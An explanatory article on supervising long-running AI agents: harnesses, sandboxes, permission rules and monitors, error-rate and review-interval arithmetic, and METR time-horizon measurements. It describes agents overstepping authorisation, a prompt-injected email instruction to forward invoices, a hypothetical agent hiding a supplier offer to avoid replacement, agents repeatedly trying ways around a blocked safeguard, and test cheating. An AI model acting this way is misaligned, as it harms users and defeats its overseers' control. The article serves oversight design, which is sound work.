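# The value and risk of long-running AI agents, and how testing and supervision can keep pace

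## What a long-running agent is and how it is supervised

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task. It can run code, search files or send messages, and it uses the result of each action to help choose the next. Unlike a chatbot, which answers one message and waits for another, an agent can keep working after a single instruction. Some developers now leave agents working for hours or days. A run is the whole sequence of actions from the instruction to the finish.

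In October 2026, Digiday's *At S4 Capital’s Monks, agents can run autonomously, unsupervised for days* described such runs at Monks, an agency within the advertising group S4 Capital. Wesley ter Haar, Monks' chief AI and revenue officer, said the agency's coding agents had worked for 36 to 48 hours while "not making mistakes". Most of the work was on Monks' own software. Staff wrote the requirements first, and on the bigger projects several agents divided the job, tested their code against the requirements and reviewed one another's work. This is all the company's own account, and the article gives no outside check of the code.

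In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026), who trains software developers, writes that agents had not done the work reliably in the cases where he was fairly sure nobody had intervened. He points to mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests detect them. In his experience, it usually shows a high chance that the code is broken and that its owners don't know. One practitioner's experience doesn't refute Monks, but it shows how a run could look faultless to the people who ordered it. Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, made a more modest claim about a longer run. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*, reported his account of a swarm of agents that worked for a week and built a web browser that "kind of works".

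In these cases, a job of several hundred steps can finish overnight because nobody has to approve each step, but for the same reason a wrong step may go uncorrected until someone reads the result. Stopping more often for review would catch more wrong steps but reduce the time saved. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call autonomy a "double-edged sword" and define it as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. By this definition, autonomy is separate from capability. Developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every action, or let a weak one do a simple job alone. Monks is debating whether to slow its work down somewhat, since two-week work cycles have shrunk to two days and staff feel tempted to let the agent "just go do it".

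### The agent loop

The model in an agent only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else and gives the model tools, memory, limits and instructions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through a small example in which a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project.

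The harness first assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, which can return either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something. Here the model returns a tool call with a command to print the README. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. Now that the prompt contains the file's text, the model can request an edit, which the harness also carries out. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call ("I added a diagram"), and control goes back to the user. The sequence of actions and results is the run's trajectory.

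Because the harness receives each command the model requests before it is run, it is also the natural place to check that command. The harness can run the command, refuse it, or hold it until a person answers.

### When a run outlasts the model's memory

Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Each tool result makes the prompt longer. Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it hands back control, enough to exhaust the window.

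Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which a model recalls the contents of its context window less accurately as the number of tokens grows, even before the window is full. Part of the explanation is that the standard design lets every token attend to every other, so n tokens have n² pairwise relationships. Increasing a prompt from 10,000 tokens to 100,000 raises the number of relationships from 100 million to 10 billion. The decline in accuracy is gradual, and is steeper in some models than in others.

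Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares the situation to a software project staffed by engineers on shifts, each of whom arrives with no memory of the shift before. Harnesses have three common ways to brief the newcomer:

- Summaries. When the window is nearly full, the harness has the model summarise the conversation and starts a fresh window from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carries over the summary and the five files it opened most recently.
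- Notes. The agent writes its progress to a file outside the window and reads the file back later. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* describes an Anthropic set-up in which an initial agent writes a list of features and a progress file, and later sessions work through them piece by piece. Without such records, agents left features half built, repeated work or declared the project finished too early.
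- Subagents. A lead agent hands a narrow job to another agent with an empty window. The subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens and return a digest of one or two thousand.

Every method of fitting a long run into the context window discards some information, and nobody can be sure in advance what the agent will need later. Suppose a user says at the start that the agent must leave the billing records alone, and the summary six hours later omits this instruction. The agent then carries on without a limit that the user believes is in force. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a partial remedy, which is to keep a complete log of the run outside both the context window and the harness. The agent can then look up earlier passages, and if the harness crashes, a new one can resume from the last recorded event. But the agent will only recover the user's instruction if something prompts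 it to look.

Harnesses can also become outdated as models change. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks prematurely as it neared its context limit, so it added resets to the harness to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, which made the resets unnecessary. So a test result for a long run applies to the model and harness together, and may not hold if either changes.

### Three measures of length

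"The agent worked for five hours" is ambiguous because the length of a run can be measured in different ways. Suppose an agent converts a company's old reporting scripts to a new programming language, a job that would take a programmer six hours. The agent takes 50 minutes and makes 240 tool calls, stopping once, after the 90th, to ask which date format to use. The length of this run is 50 minutes by the clock, six hours in human working time, or 150 tool calls in its longest stretch without human input.

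Clock time is the easiest measure to record. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts it from when Claude Code starts work to when it stops, whether because it has finished, it has a question or the user has interrupted it. Clock time depends heavily on speed, so a faster model or subagents working in parallel will shorten it even when the user has delegated just as much work.

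The difficulty of a task is measured by how long a person takes to do it. The evaluation organisation METR uses this measure for its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model ran. OpenAI uses the same measure when it says that its agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human intervention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

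The number of actions an agent takes without human input is the most useful measure for supervision, because each action can go wrong unseen. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic (2025) found that the longest unbroken chain of tool calls in a Claude Code transcript grew from an average of 9.8 in February 2025 to 21.2 in August. The measure is crude, because reading a file and deleting a database each count as one action. It would still be more informative about the Monks runs than their duration of 36 to 48 hours. That is clock time, and the account does not give the number of actions or how long the same work would have taken a programmer.

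### How people supervise a run

People supervise agents in four main ways, and often mix them.

The most cautious way to supervise an agent is to approve each action. By default, Claude Code shows a permission prompt and waits for an answer before it runs a command or changes a file. But people tire of reviewing these prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of them and over time stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The method also requires someone to stay at the screen, so it cannot be used for an overnight run.

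Approving a plan moves the user's decision to the start of the task. Feng and colleagues describe an agent asked to study the economic effects of generative AI. It proposes to read the literature, form research questions and then collect data. The user tells it to leave out data collection until the questions are settled, and the agent revises the plan. Users can read a plan quickly and catch a wrong direction early, but a plan cannot cover problems nobody foresaw, such as a missing password or a folder that turns out to belong to another team.

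One way to supervise an agent is to watch it work and interrupt when a step looks wrong. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. This works only if the supervisor is watching and recognises a bad step before it takes effect. The agent can help by stopping to ask when an instruction is unclear.

The last way to supervise an agent is to review its finished work. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, Holloran (2026) describes a small computer that wakes five times a day and starts an unattended Claude Code session on eight of his software projects. The agent fixes faults, builds the features he requested the night before and opens pull requests, which are proposed changes that take effect only when someone accepts them. Holloran then reviews and merges them. Reviewing finished work suits software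 well because a pull request keeps the work separate until he has read it. It offers much less protection against actions that take effect immediately, such as sending an email, because a later review can't undo them.

Feng and colleagues cover much the same ground with five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The observer can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The approver responds only when the agent is stuck or is about to take a consequential action. Feng and colleagues point out that a disengaged approver may approve anything, and that the agent must reliably recognize which actions are consequential.

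### Limits in software

Software can enforce limits on an agent when no person is watching. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that restricts what the agent can reach, for instance to one folder with no internet access. These restrictions hold whatever the agent tries, but only for actions that take place inside the sandbox. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that Codex supplies; tools that users connect from elsewhere must enforce their own limits. Useful work also tends to require connections to a network or company system, and each one weakens the sandbox's isolation. In its hosted agent service, Anthropic therefore keeps passwords and access tokens out of the sandbox, so that code running inside the sandbox cannot read them.

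Permission rules determine in advance which actions the harness allows, which it blocks and which it refers to a person. Claude Code, for example, allows file searches without asking the user, since they change nothing. Rules fail when they are too broad. A user who is tired of approving actions may allow all Python scripts, which can do nearly anything.

In automated approval, such as Claude Code's auto mode, a second model replaces the human approver and allows or blocks each action. A trajectory monitor reviews the sequence of actions and can pause the run. It is meant to catch harm that no single step reveals. For example, opening a customer list, compressing a file and uploading a file may each be routine, but together they may leak customer data.

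### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic's post on auto mode lists four reasons. The everyday examples here are illustrations, except where they come from the company's log of incidents.

Overeager behaviour is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent asked to book a meeting room when all the rooms are taken might cancel a colleague's booking. In a case from Anthropic's log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a software project). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Such actions are hard to spot because they look like sensible problem-solving.

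An agent makes an honest mistake when it is wrong about what an action will affect. For example, it might delete a real customer list that it believes is a test copy. Telling the agent to ask when in doubt may not help, because it sees no reason for doubt.

In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in something the agent will read. For example, a user asks for a summary of the day's email, and the agent obeys a line in one message that instructs it to forward all recent invoices to an unfamiliar address.

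A misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. For example, an agent asked to compare software suppliers might leave out the best offer because accepting it would mean replacing the agent. Before June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release.

Blocking the action is the right response in all four cases, and a check at that point can do so without identifying the cause. The cause matters more when a supervisor is deciding whether to believe the agent's own explanation. That explanation is useful evidence about a mistake, but it may be misleading after an injection or if the model is misaligned.

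### Two ways a check can be wrong

Any check on an agent's actions, human or automatic, can make two kinds of error. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. The miss rate, which Anthropic calls the false-negative rate, is the share of dangerous actions it lets through.

Suppose an agent attempts ten actions, eight harmless and two dangerous. A lenient check blocks one harmless action and one dangerous one. A strict check blocks three harmless actions and both dangerous ones. A tired reviewer approves all ten, including the two dangerous ones.

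| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1 of 8 | 1 of 2 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Strict | 3 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 37.5% | 0% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0% | 100% |

A single accuracy score hides the fact that the two rates have different denominators. The tired reviewer and the lenient check each judge eight in ten actions correctly. The strict check judges only seven in ten correctly, even though it is the only one that stops every dangerous action. In real runs, dangerous actions are far rarer than two in ten. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time.

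## The arithmetic of errors and interruptions

A small chance of error at each step becomes a large one over a long run. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time regardless of what came before. Its chance of finishing the task is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The agent in the earlier example made 240 tool calls to convert a company's reporting scripts. At the same error rate, all 240 would go right 9% of the time. To finish that job nine times in ten, the agent could make no more than about one error in 2,300 calls.

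This calculation assumes that errors occur independently and that a single error causes the task to fail. It also depends on the number of steps, which is a crude measure of a run.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) measured the length of a task in time instead of steps. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need to do the work. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. Radioactive substances have a half-life for the same reason, since each atom has the same chance of decaying in the next minute however long it has lasted.

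If errors arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of getting through a task of length t without one is e^(−λt). Writing h for the length at which this chance is one half gives a simpler form:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a half-life of two hours succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord used this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

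The half-life h also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The agent succeeds at rate p on tasks of length h × log₂(1/p), so its 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the length by about ten. An agent that finishes half of its eight-hour tasks would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

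Ord fitted this constant-hazard curve, which has one adjustable parameter, to METR's results. Judging by eye, he found that it matched them about as well as METR's own two-parameter curve, and he called for a formal test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Given that 50% horizon, a constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes.

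The same shape also appeared in results on quite different problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted the curve to 22 models' results on mathematical programming puzzles. The half-lives ranged from 0.12 hours for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4.07 hours for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting. But each fit used only six averages, so even a good fit is weak evidence about what happens inside any one task. The estimates also depended on how the problems were grouped. GPT-5.4's half-life rose from 3.76 to 5.01 hours when they were sorted into eight groups instead of five.

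### Where the prediction fails

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the theory much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's estimates of its time horizon on METR's original set of tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success. If the hazard were constant, the 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The 27-minute estimate implies a half-life of only 84 minutes, and an agent with that half-life would succeed on about 9% of tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 50%. So the model did worse on short tasks and better on long ones than any single half-life allows.

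One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent faces equal numbers of hard and easy tasks, with a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard ones and 40 hours on the easy ones. Although its hazard is constant within each task, its overall 50% horizon is about 140 minutes and its 80% horizon about 22 minutes, a ratio of 0.16 instead of the 0.32 that a single half-life would give. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and nearly all of the agent's successes at long lengths are on easy tasks. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote.

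This spread in difficulty seems real, but its size is disputed. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much it matters. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, his model gave an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks drawn at random. Delegating real work is closer to the random draw. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar model gave 80% horizons for recent leading models about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as differences in difficulty.

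The other explanation is that agents recover from mistakes, or at least become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Hamilton (2026) tested this with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale and κ determines whether the hazard is constant (κ = 1) or falls with time (κ < 1). Hamilton found that κ was about 0.37 for people and 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models. This persuaded Ord, who withdrew his earlier hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and wrote that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate".

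A falling hazard rate explains only part of the Opus 4.5 gap. With κ at 0.6, which Ord took as typical of agents, the predicted 80% horizon is about 44 minutes. Reaching 27 minutes would require a κ of about 0.48. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like κ, and was "pretty puzzled" when Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other agents.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such curves can't show whether the hazard falls as a task goes on. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mix of tasks, each with a constant hazard, can reproduce METR's curve exactly. For Opus 4.5 the ratio is 0.09. Hazards that rise during each task can also produce the curve if the tasks vary enough in difficulty.

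Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard falls as a task goes on. If the hazard is constant, an agent should succeed in two out of two runs of a one-hour task as often as it succeeds in a single run of a two-hour task. If the hazard falls, the two successes should be rarer, because the second hour of a long task is safer than a fresh first hour. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's published runs and found no model with clear evidence of a falling hazard. For all five leading models in the original data, the results pointed toward a rising hazard, but that finding disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao kept only tasks whose human times came from actual attempts. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and the comparison depends on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. The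 paper gives little support to the idea that agents become safer as a task goes on.

Some of the gap may be an artefact of measurement. METR's note on its modelling choices (2026) explains that occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When METR counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The estimates are also imprecise. METR's separate note on the limits of the method (2026) puts the lower end of the range for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 1 hour 49 minutes. With a constant hazard, that value would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, although any new estimate would change the estimated 80% horizon too.

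These explanations matter to a supervisor deciding how far to trust a run that has gone well so far. In the example with two kinds of task, an hour without an error lowers the chance that the task is the hard kind from 50% to 20%. The supervisor can then reasonably check less often because the task is probably easy, although the agent is no more dependable than before. The supervisor must first have verified that hour of work, since an unnoticed error looks the same as no error.

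Not knowing which curve is right matters most at high reliability. Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain".

### How often to check work that can be undone

When an error can be undone, the loss is the work that the agent has to repeat. Checking more often reduces that loss but takes time, so there is a best interval between checks.

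Let k be the number of hours between checks, c the hours each check takes and λ the average number of errors per hour. Checking costs c/k per hour of work. An error may occur anywhere between two checks, so on average the agent builds on it for half an interval before anyone finds it. The lost work therefore comes to λk/2 per hour, and the total cost is

c/k + λk/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is smallest where its slope, −c/k² + λ/2, equals zero, which gives

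k = √(2c/λ)

At this interval, the time spent on checks equals the time lost to errors. If a check takes 5 minutes and the agent makes one error every 8 hours, the best interval is √(2 × 1/12 × 8), or about 1.15 hours. The total time taken by checks and errors at some other intervals, in minutes per hour of work, is as follows.

| Interval between checks | Checking | Repeating lost work | Total |
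|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 20.0 | 0.9 | 20.9 |
| 30 minutes | 10.0 | 1.9 | 11.9 |
| 1.15 hours | 4.3 | 4.3 | 8.7 |
| 2 hours | 2.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 |
| 4 hours | 1.3 | 15.0 | 16.3 |

If errors become four times rarer, at one every 32 hours, the best interval between checks only doubles, to about 2.3 hours, because it grows with the square root of the average time between errors. An agent that makes a hundredth as many errors should run ten times as long between checks.

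The formula comes from work on checkpointing, in which a long computation periodically saves its state so that a crash doesn't send it back to the beginning. Each save takes time. John Young published the formula in 1974 in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*. Operators notice a crash at once and lose the work done since the last save, whereas they don't notice an agent's error until the next check and lose the work done after the error. The average loss in both cases is half an interval, so the same formula applies.

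This assumes the reviewer can find where the agent went wrong. If the reviewer knows only that something is wrong and discards the whole interval, each error wastes k hours of work instead of k/2, and the best interval falls to 49 minutes. If the reviewer misses half the errors present at each check, each error wastes even more work, because the agent keeps building on a missed error until a later check catches it. The best interval is then 40 minutes, and the total time spent on checks and lost to errors rises from 8.7 to 15 minutes per hour.

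Half-lives are measured in human working time, but a supervisor schedules checks by the clock, so the units need converting. The agent that converted the reporting scripts did six hours of human work in 50 minutes. At that speed, one error per eight hours of human work becomes one every 67 minutes, and the best interval between checks is 26 minutes of clock time. The formula also values an hour of the agent's time the same as an hour of the reviewer's. If the reviewer's time is worth ten times as much, a 5-minute check counts as 50 minutes of agent time. With one error per eight hours of clock time, the best interval is then about 3.7 hours.

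### When to ask before an action that cannot be undone

The interval formula doesn't cover actions that cannot be undone. Foster (2026) notes in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* that agents often take actions whose effects are difficult or impossible to reverse. For these actions, the choice is whether the agent should ask a person first.

Let p be the chance that the action causes harm, L the loss if it does, c the cost of asking and r the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is pL. If it asks, it pays c, and the reviewer's misses leave an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. Asking is cheaper when c + (1 − r)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to

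r × p × L > c

Suppose an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $50,000 loss, and asking a reviewer first costs $10 of their time. The expected loss without asking is $50. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful actions prevents $45 of that loss on average, so the agent should ask. A reviewer who catches 13.6%, the rate in one of the experiments discussed later, prevents only $6.80, which is less than the cost of asking. The reviewer has to catch at least 20% of harmful actions for asking to be worth $10.

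With the weaker reviewer, the action still carries an expected loss of $50. The inequality shows only that asking this reviewer is a poor way to reduce that loss. If the action is worth less than $50 to the user, the agent should not take it. Otherwise, the user could reduce L, for example by making a backup so that a deletion can be undone. Reviewers also refuse some harmless actions, and the value lost as a result adds to the cost of asking. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions worth $100 each, a question effectively costs $15 instead of $10.

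Asking too often makes review less effective, because r falls as the reviewer gets more questions. Suppose an agent takes 100 irreversible actions in a day, each of which could cause a $50,000 loss. Ten have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing that loss, and the other 90 have a 1 in 20,000 chance. If the agent asks about only the ten riskier actions, and an attentive reviewer catches 90% of the harmful ones, the questions cost $100 and prevent an expected loss of $450. If it asks about all 100 and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 13.6%, the questions cost $1,000 and prevent an expected loss of about $99. The 90 extra questions therefore reduce the user's protection, even if the reviewer's time is free. The size of this drop in the catch rate is assumed, but users accept 93% of Claude Code prompts, which at least suggests how habitual approval can become.

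### From Horvitz to adjustable autonomy

Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, used the same kind of reasoning in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. His example was LookOut, a program that read incoming email and helped users schedule the meetings it mentioned. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted this help and compared the expected value of doing nothing, asking and acting. It did nothing when the probability was below a lower threshold, acted when it was above a higher one, and asked when it was in between. Horvitz also argued that software should take into account what the user is attending to, because a question is more disruptive when the user is concentrating.

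The inequality above covers the choice between asking and acting. Research on adjustable autonomy, in which control passes between a person and a machine during a task, also considers what happens when the person doesn't answer. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes strategies for transferring control that weigh the quality of each party's decisions against delays and the effort of coordination. Besides asking and acting, the agent can wait, refuse or hand over control.

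Delay can change whether it is worth asking before acting. Suppose an agent asks its question at 11 pm, the user replies at 7 am, and each idle hour costs $20. The delay raises the cost of asking from $10 to $170. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions and the possible loss is $50,000, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of harm exceeds about one in 265, compared with one in 4,500 without the delay. Most of the extra $160 disappears if the agent can set the action aside and continue with other work, so how a job is arranged can matter as much as how cautious the agent is.

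The loss also depends on what the user cares about. Mirsky and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that may reschedule a routine appointment by itself but should not cancel an important meeting. Both are changes to a calendar, so a rule based on the type of action would treat them alike.

### What the agent has to know about itself

Someone has to estimate p for each action to apply the inequality, and in a run of several hours that job often falls to the agent. The estimate has to be accurate at very small probabilities. In the $50,000 example, the attentive reviewer is worth consulting when the chance of harm is one in 1,000 but not when it is one in 10,000. An agent that is "99% sure" an action is safe isn't sure enough to skip the review, since a 1% chance of harm is far above either figure. An observer would need to see about 3,000 similar actions without harm to be 95%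 confident that the true rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

An agent's risk estimates can be right on average and still not help it choose when to ask. Suppose it assigns a one-in-a-thousand risk to every action, and one action in a thousand does turn out to be harmful. Because every estimate is the same, the agent will ask about every action or none. Mirsky and colleagues draw on research into metacognition, the ability to judge one's own thinking. That research distinguishes the confidence people express from their ability to tell their correct judgements from their mistaken ones. To ask at the right moments, an agent needs the second ability.

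Honest mistakes are the hardest case, because the agent will set p close to zero and, following the inequality, go ahead. It therefore makes sense to set a minimum value of p for some kinds of action, such as deletions on a shared server, whatever the agent believes about the particular case. The agent will then ask some unnecessary questions, but the minimum protects against errors it cannot see.

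### Where the models break down

Nobody knows the error rate of a new agent on a new job, but this matters little for work that can be undone. If the supervisor's estimate of λ is wrong by a factor of four, the interval between checks is wrong by a factor of two, and the total cost is only 25% above the minimum. A wrong estimate matters much more for irreversible actions, because an estimate of p that is ten times too low can make acting look clearly right when the agent should clearly ask. A short record of success isn't enough to establish the error rate. Even if the longest run at Monks, 48 hours, was faultless, it would rule out only error rates above about one every 16 hours, at 95% confidence.

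Errors also come in clusters. Suppose 90% of an agent's runs are free of errors, while in the other 10% it starts from a false belief and gets one step in ten wrong. Its average error rate is 1% per step, the same as in the calculation that opened this section, but it completes 90% of its 100-step tasks without an error instead of 37%, and each bad run contains about ten errors. In METR's data, outcomes also cluster across repeated attempts. Zhao reports an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% that independent errors would have produced. An agent that fails a task once is therefore likely to fail it again. Reviewers' errors can cluster too. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of dangerous actions would together miss 1% if their errors were independent, but may still miss close to 10% if they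 share the same blind spots.

Rare losses can account for most of the average. Suppose again that one action in a thousand causes harm and that the average loss is $50,000. But now 99 harms in 100 cost $1,000 each, and one in 100 costs $4.9 million. A company that has watched 10,000 actions will have seen about ten harms, with a 90% chance that none was the large one. If none was, the company would estimate the average loss at $1,000 and the expected loss per action at $1, and conclude that a $10 question is never worth asking. Even the correct average may be a poor guide if a single $4.9 million loss would bankrupt the company.

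The models also assume that harm occurs at random, which is wrong for an agent that is trying to get around a limit. Such an agent may be misaligned, or may simply be trying hard to finish a task that a safeguard has blocked. If a check lets through 5% of dangerous actions and judges each one independently, an agent that tries 20 different ways to do the same thing has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. A harness that ends the run after three refusals reduces that chance to 14%.

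## Tests of how long agents can work alone

Supervisors have to get the error rates for these calculations from tests. The best known is METR's, the source of most of the horizons in the previous section.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained, has clear instructions and produces a result that a program can check. In two examples from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, training a classifier takes a person about 45 minutes and training a robust image model takes about four hours.

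To time the tasks, METR contracts skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks. The professionals are new to the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who maintains the code might need much less.

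METR then starts six independent runs of the agent on each task, with a limit on time and tokens. Software and staff flag runs that may have exploited the scoring, and human reviewers decide how to score them. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes as predicting success from the logarithm of the human time. For a task of length t, the predicted chance of success is

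S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. Setting S to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × 0.25^(1/β). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon of 59 minutes and 80% horizon of 15 minutes correspond to a β of about 1, which implies about a 20% chance of finishing a four-hour task. For Claude Opus 4.5, β was about 0.6, so its success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer.

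METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour work. An example of a long task is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The 48-hour run at Monks could have been either kind. If it was a queue of small features, an agent with a horizon of an hour or two might have managed most of it.

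### How fast horizons have grown

In March 2025, METR first estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster since then. The first four figures in the table below come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the last comes from The Decoder.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
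| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled every 4.7 months on average between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months.

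The size of the acceleration depends heavily on METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, which, as Lee points out, has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. At the low end, the doubling time since o1 would be 4.8 months, still shorter than the average of 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1. At the high end, it would be 2.1 months.

The human times are uncertain too. METR treats each one as exact, although some are based on only a few attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, includes this uncertainty in the calculation. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because they would have needed longer than those who succeeded. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could be about 5 hours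 or about 28.

The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount does not affect the doubling time, because it cancels out when one horizon is divided by another. The error would not cancel if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and growth look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. ErnestScribbler's results suggest that this objection weakens the estimates of horizons in hours more than the estimate of the trend.

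A doubling may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks and dropped METR's assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost in a straight line elsewhere. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Much of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls between 2 and 30 minutes, so it may represent less progress than the later rise from o1 to Opus 4.6.

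### Where the yardstick runs out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current suite. Only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs both shorter and longer tasks, including some that are too hard for the agent. Once an agent solves most of the longest tasks, the data barely limit how high the estimate could be. With only five tasks of 16 hours or more, a different outcome on one changes the success rate for that group by 20 percentage points. Running each task six times adds little information, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

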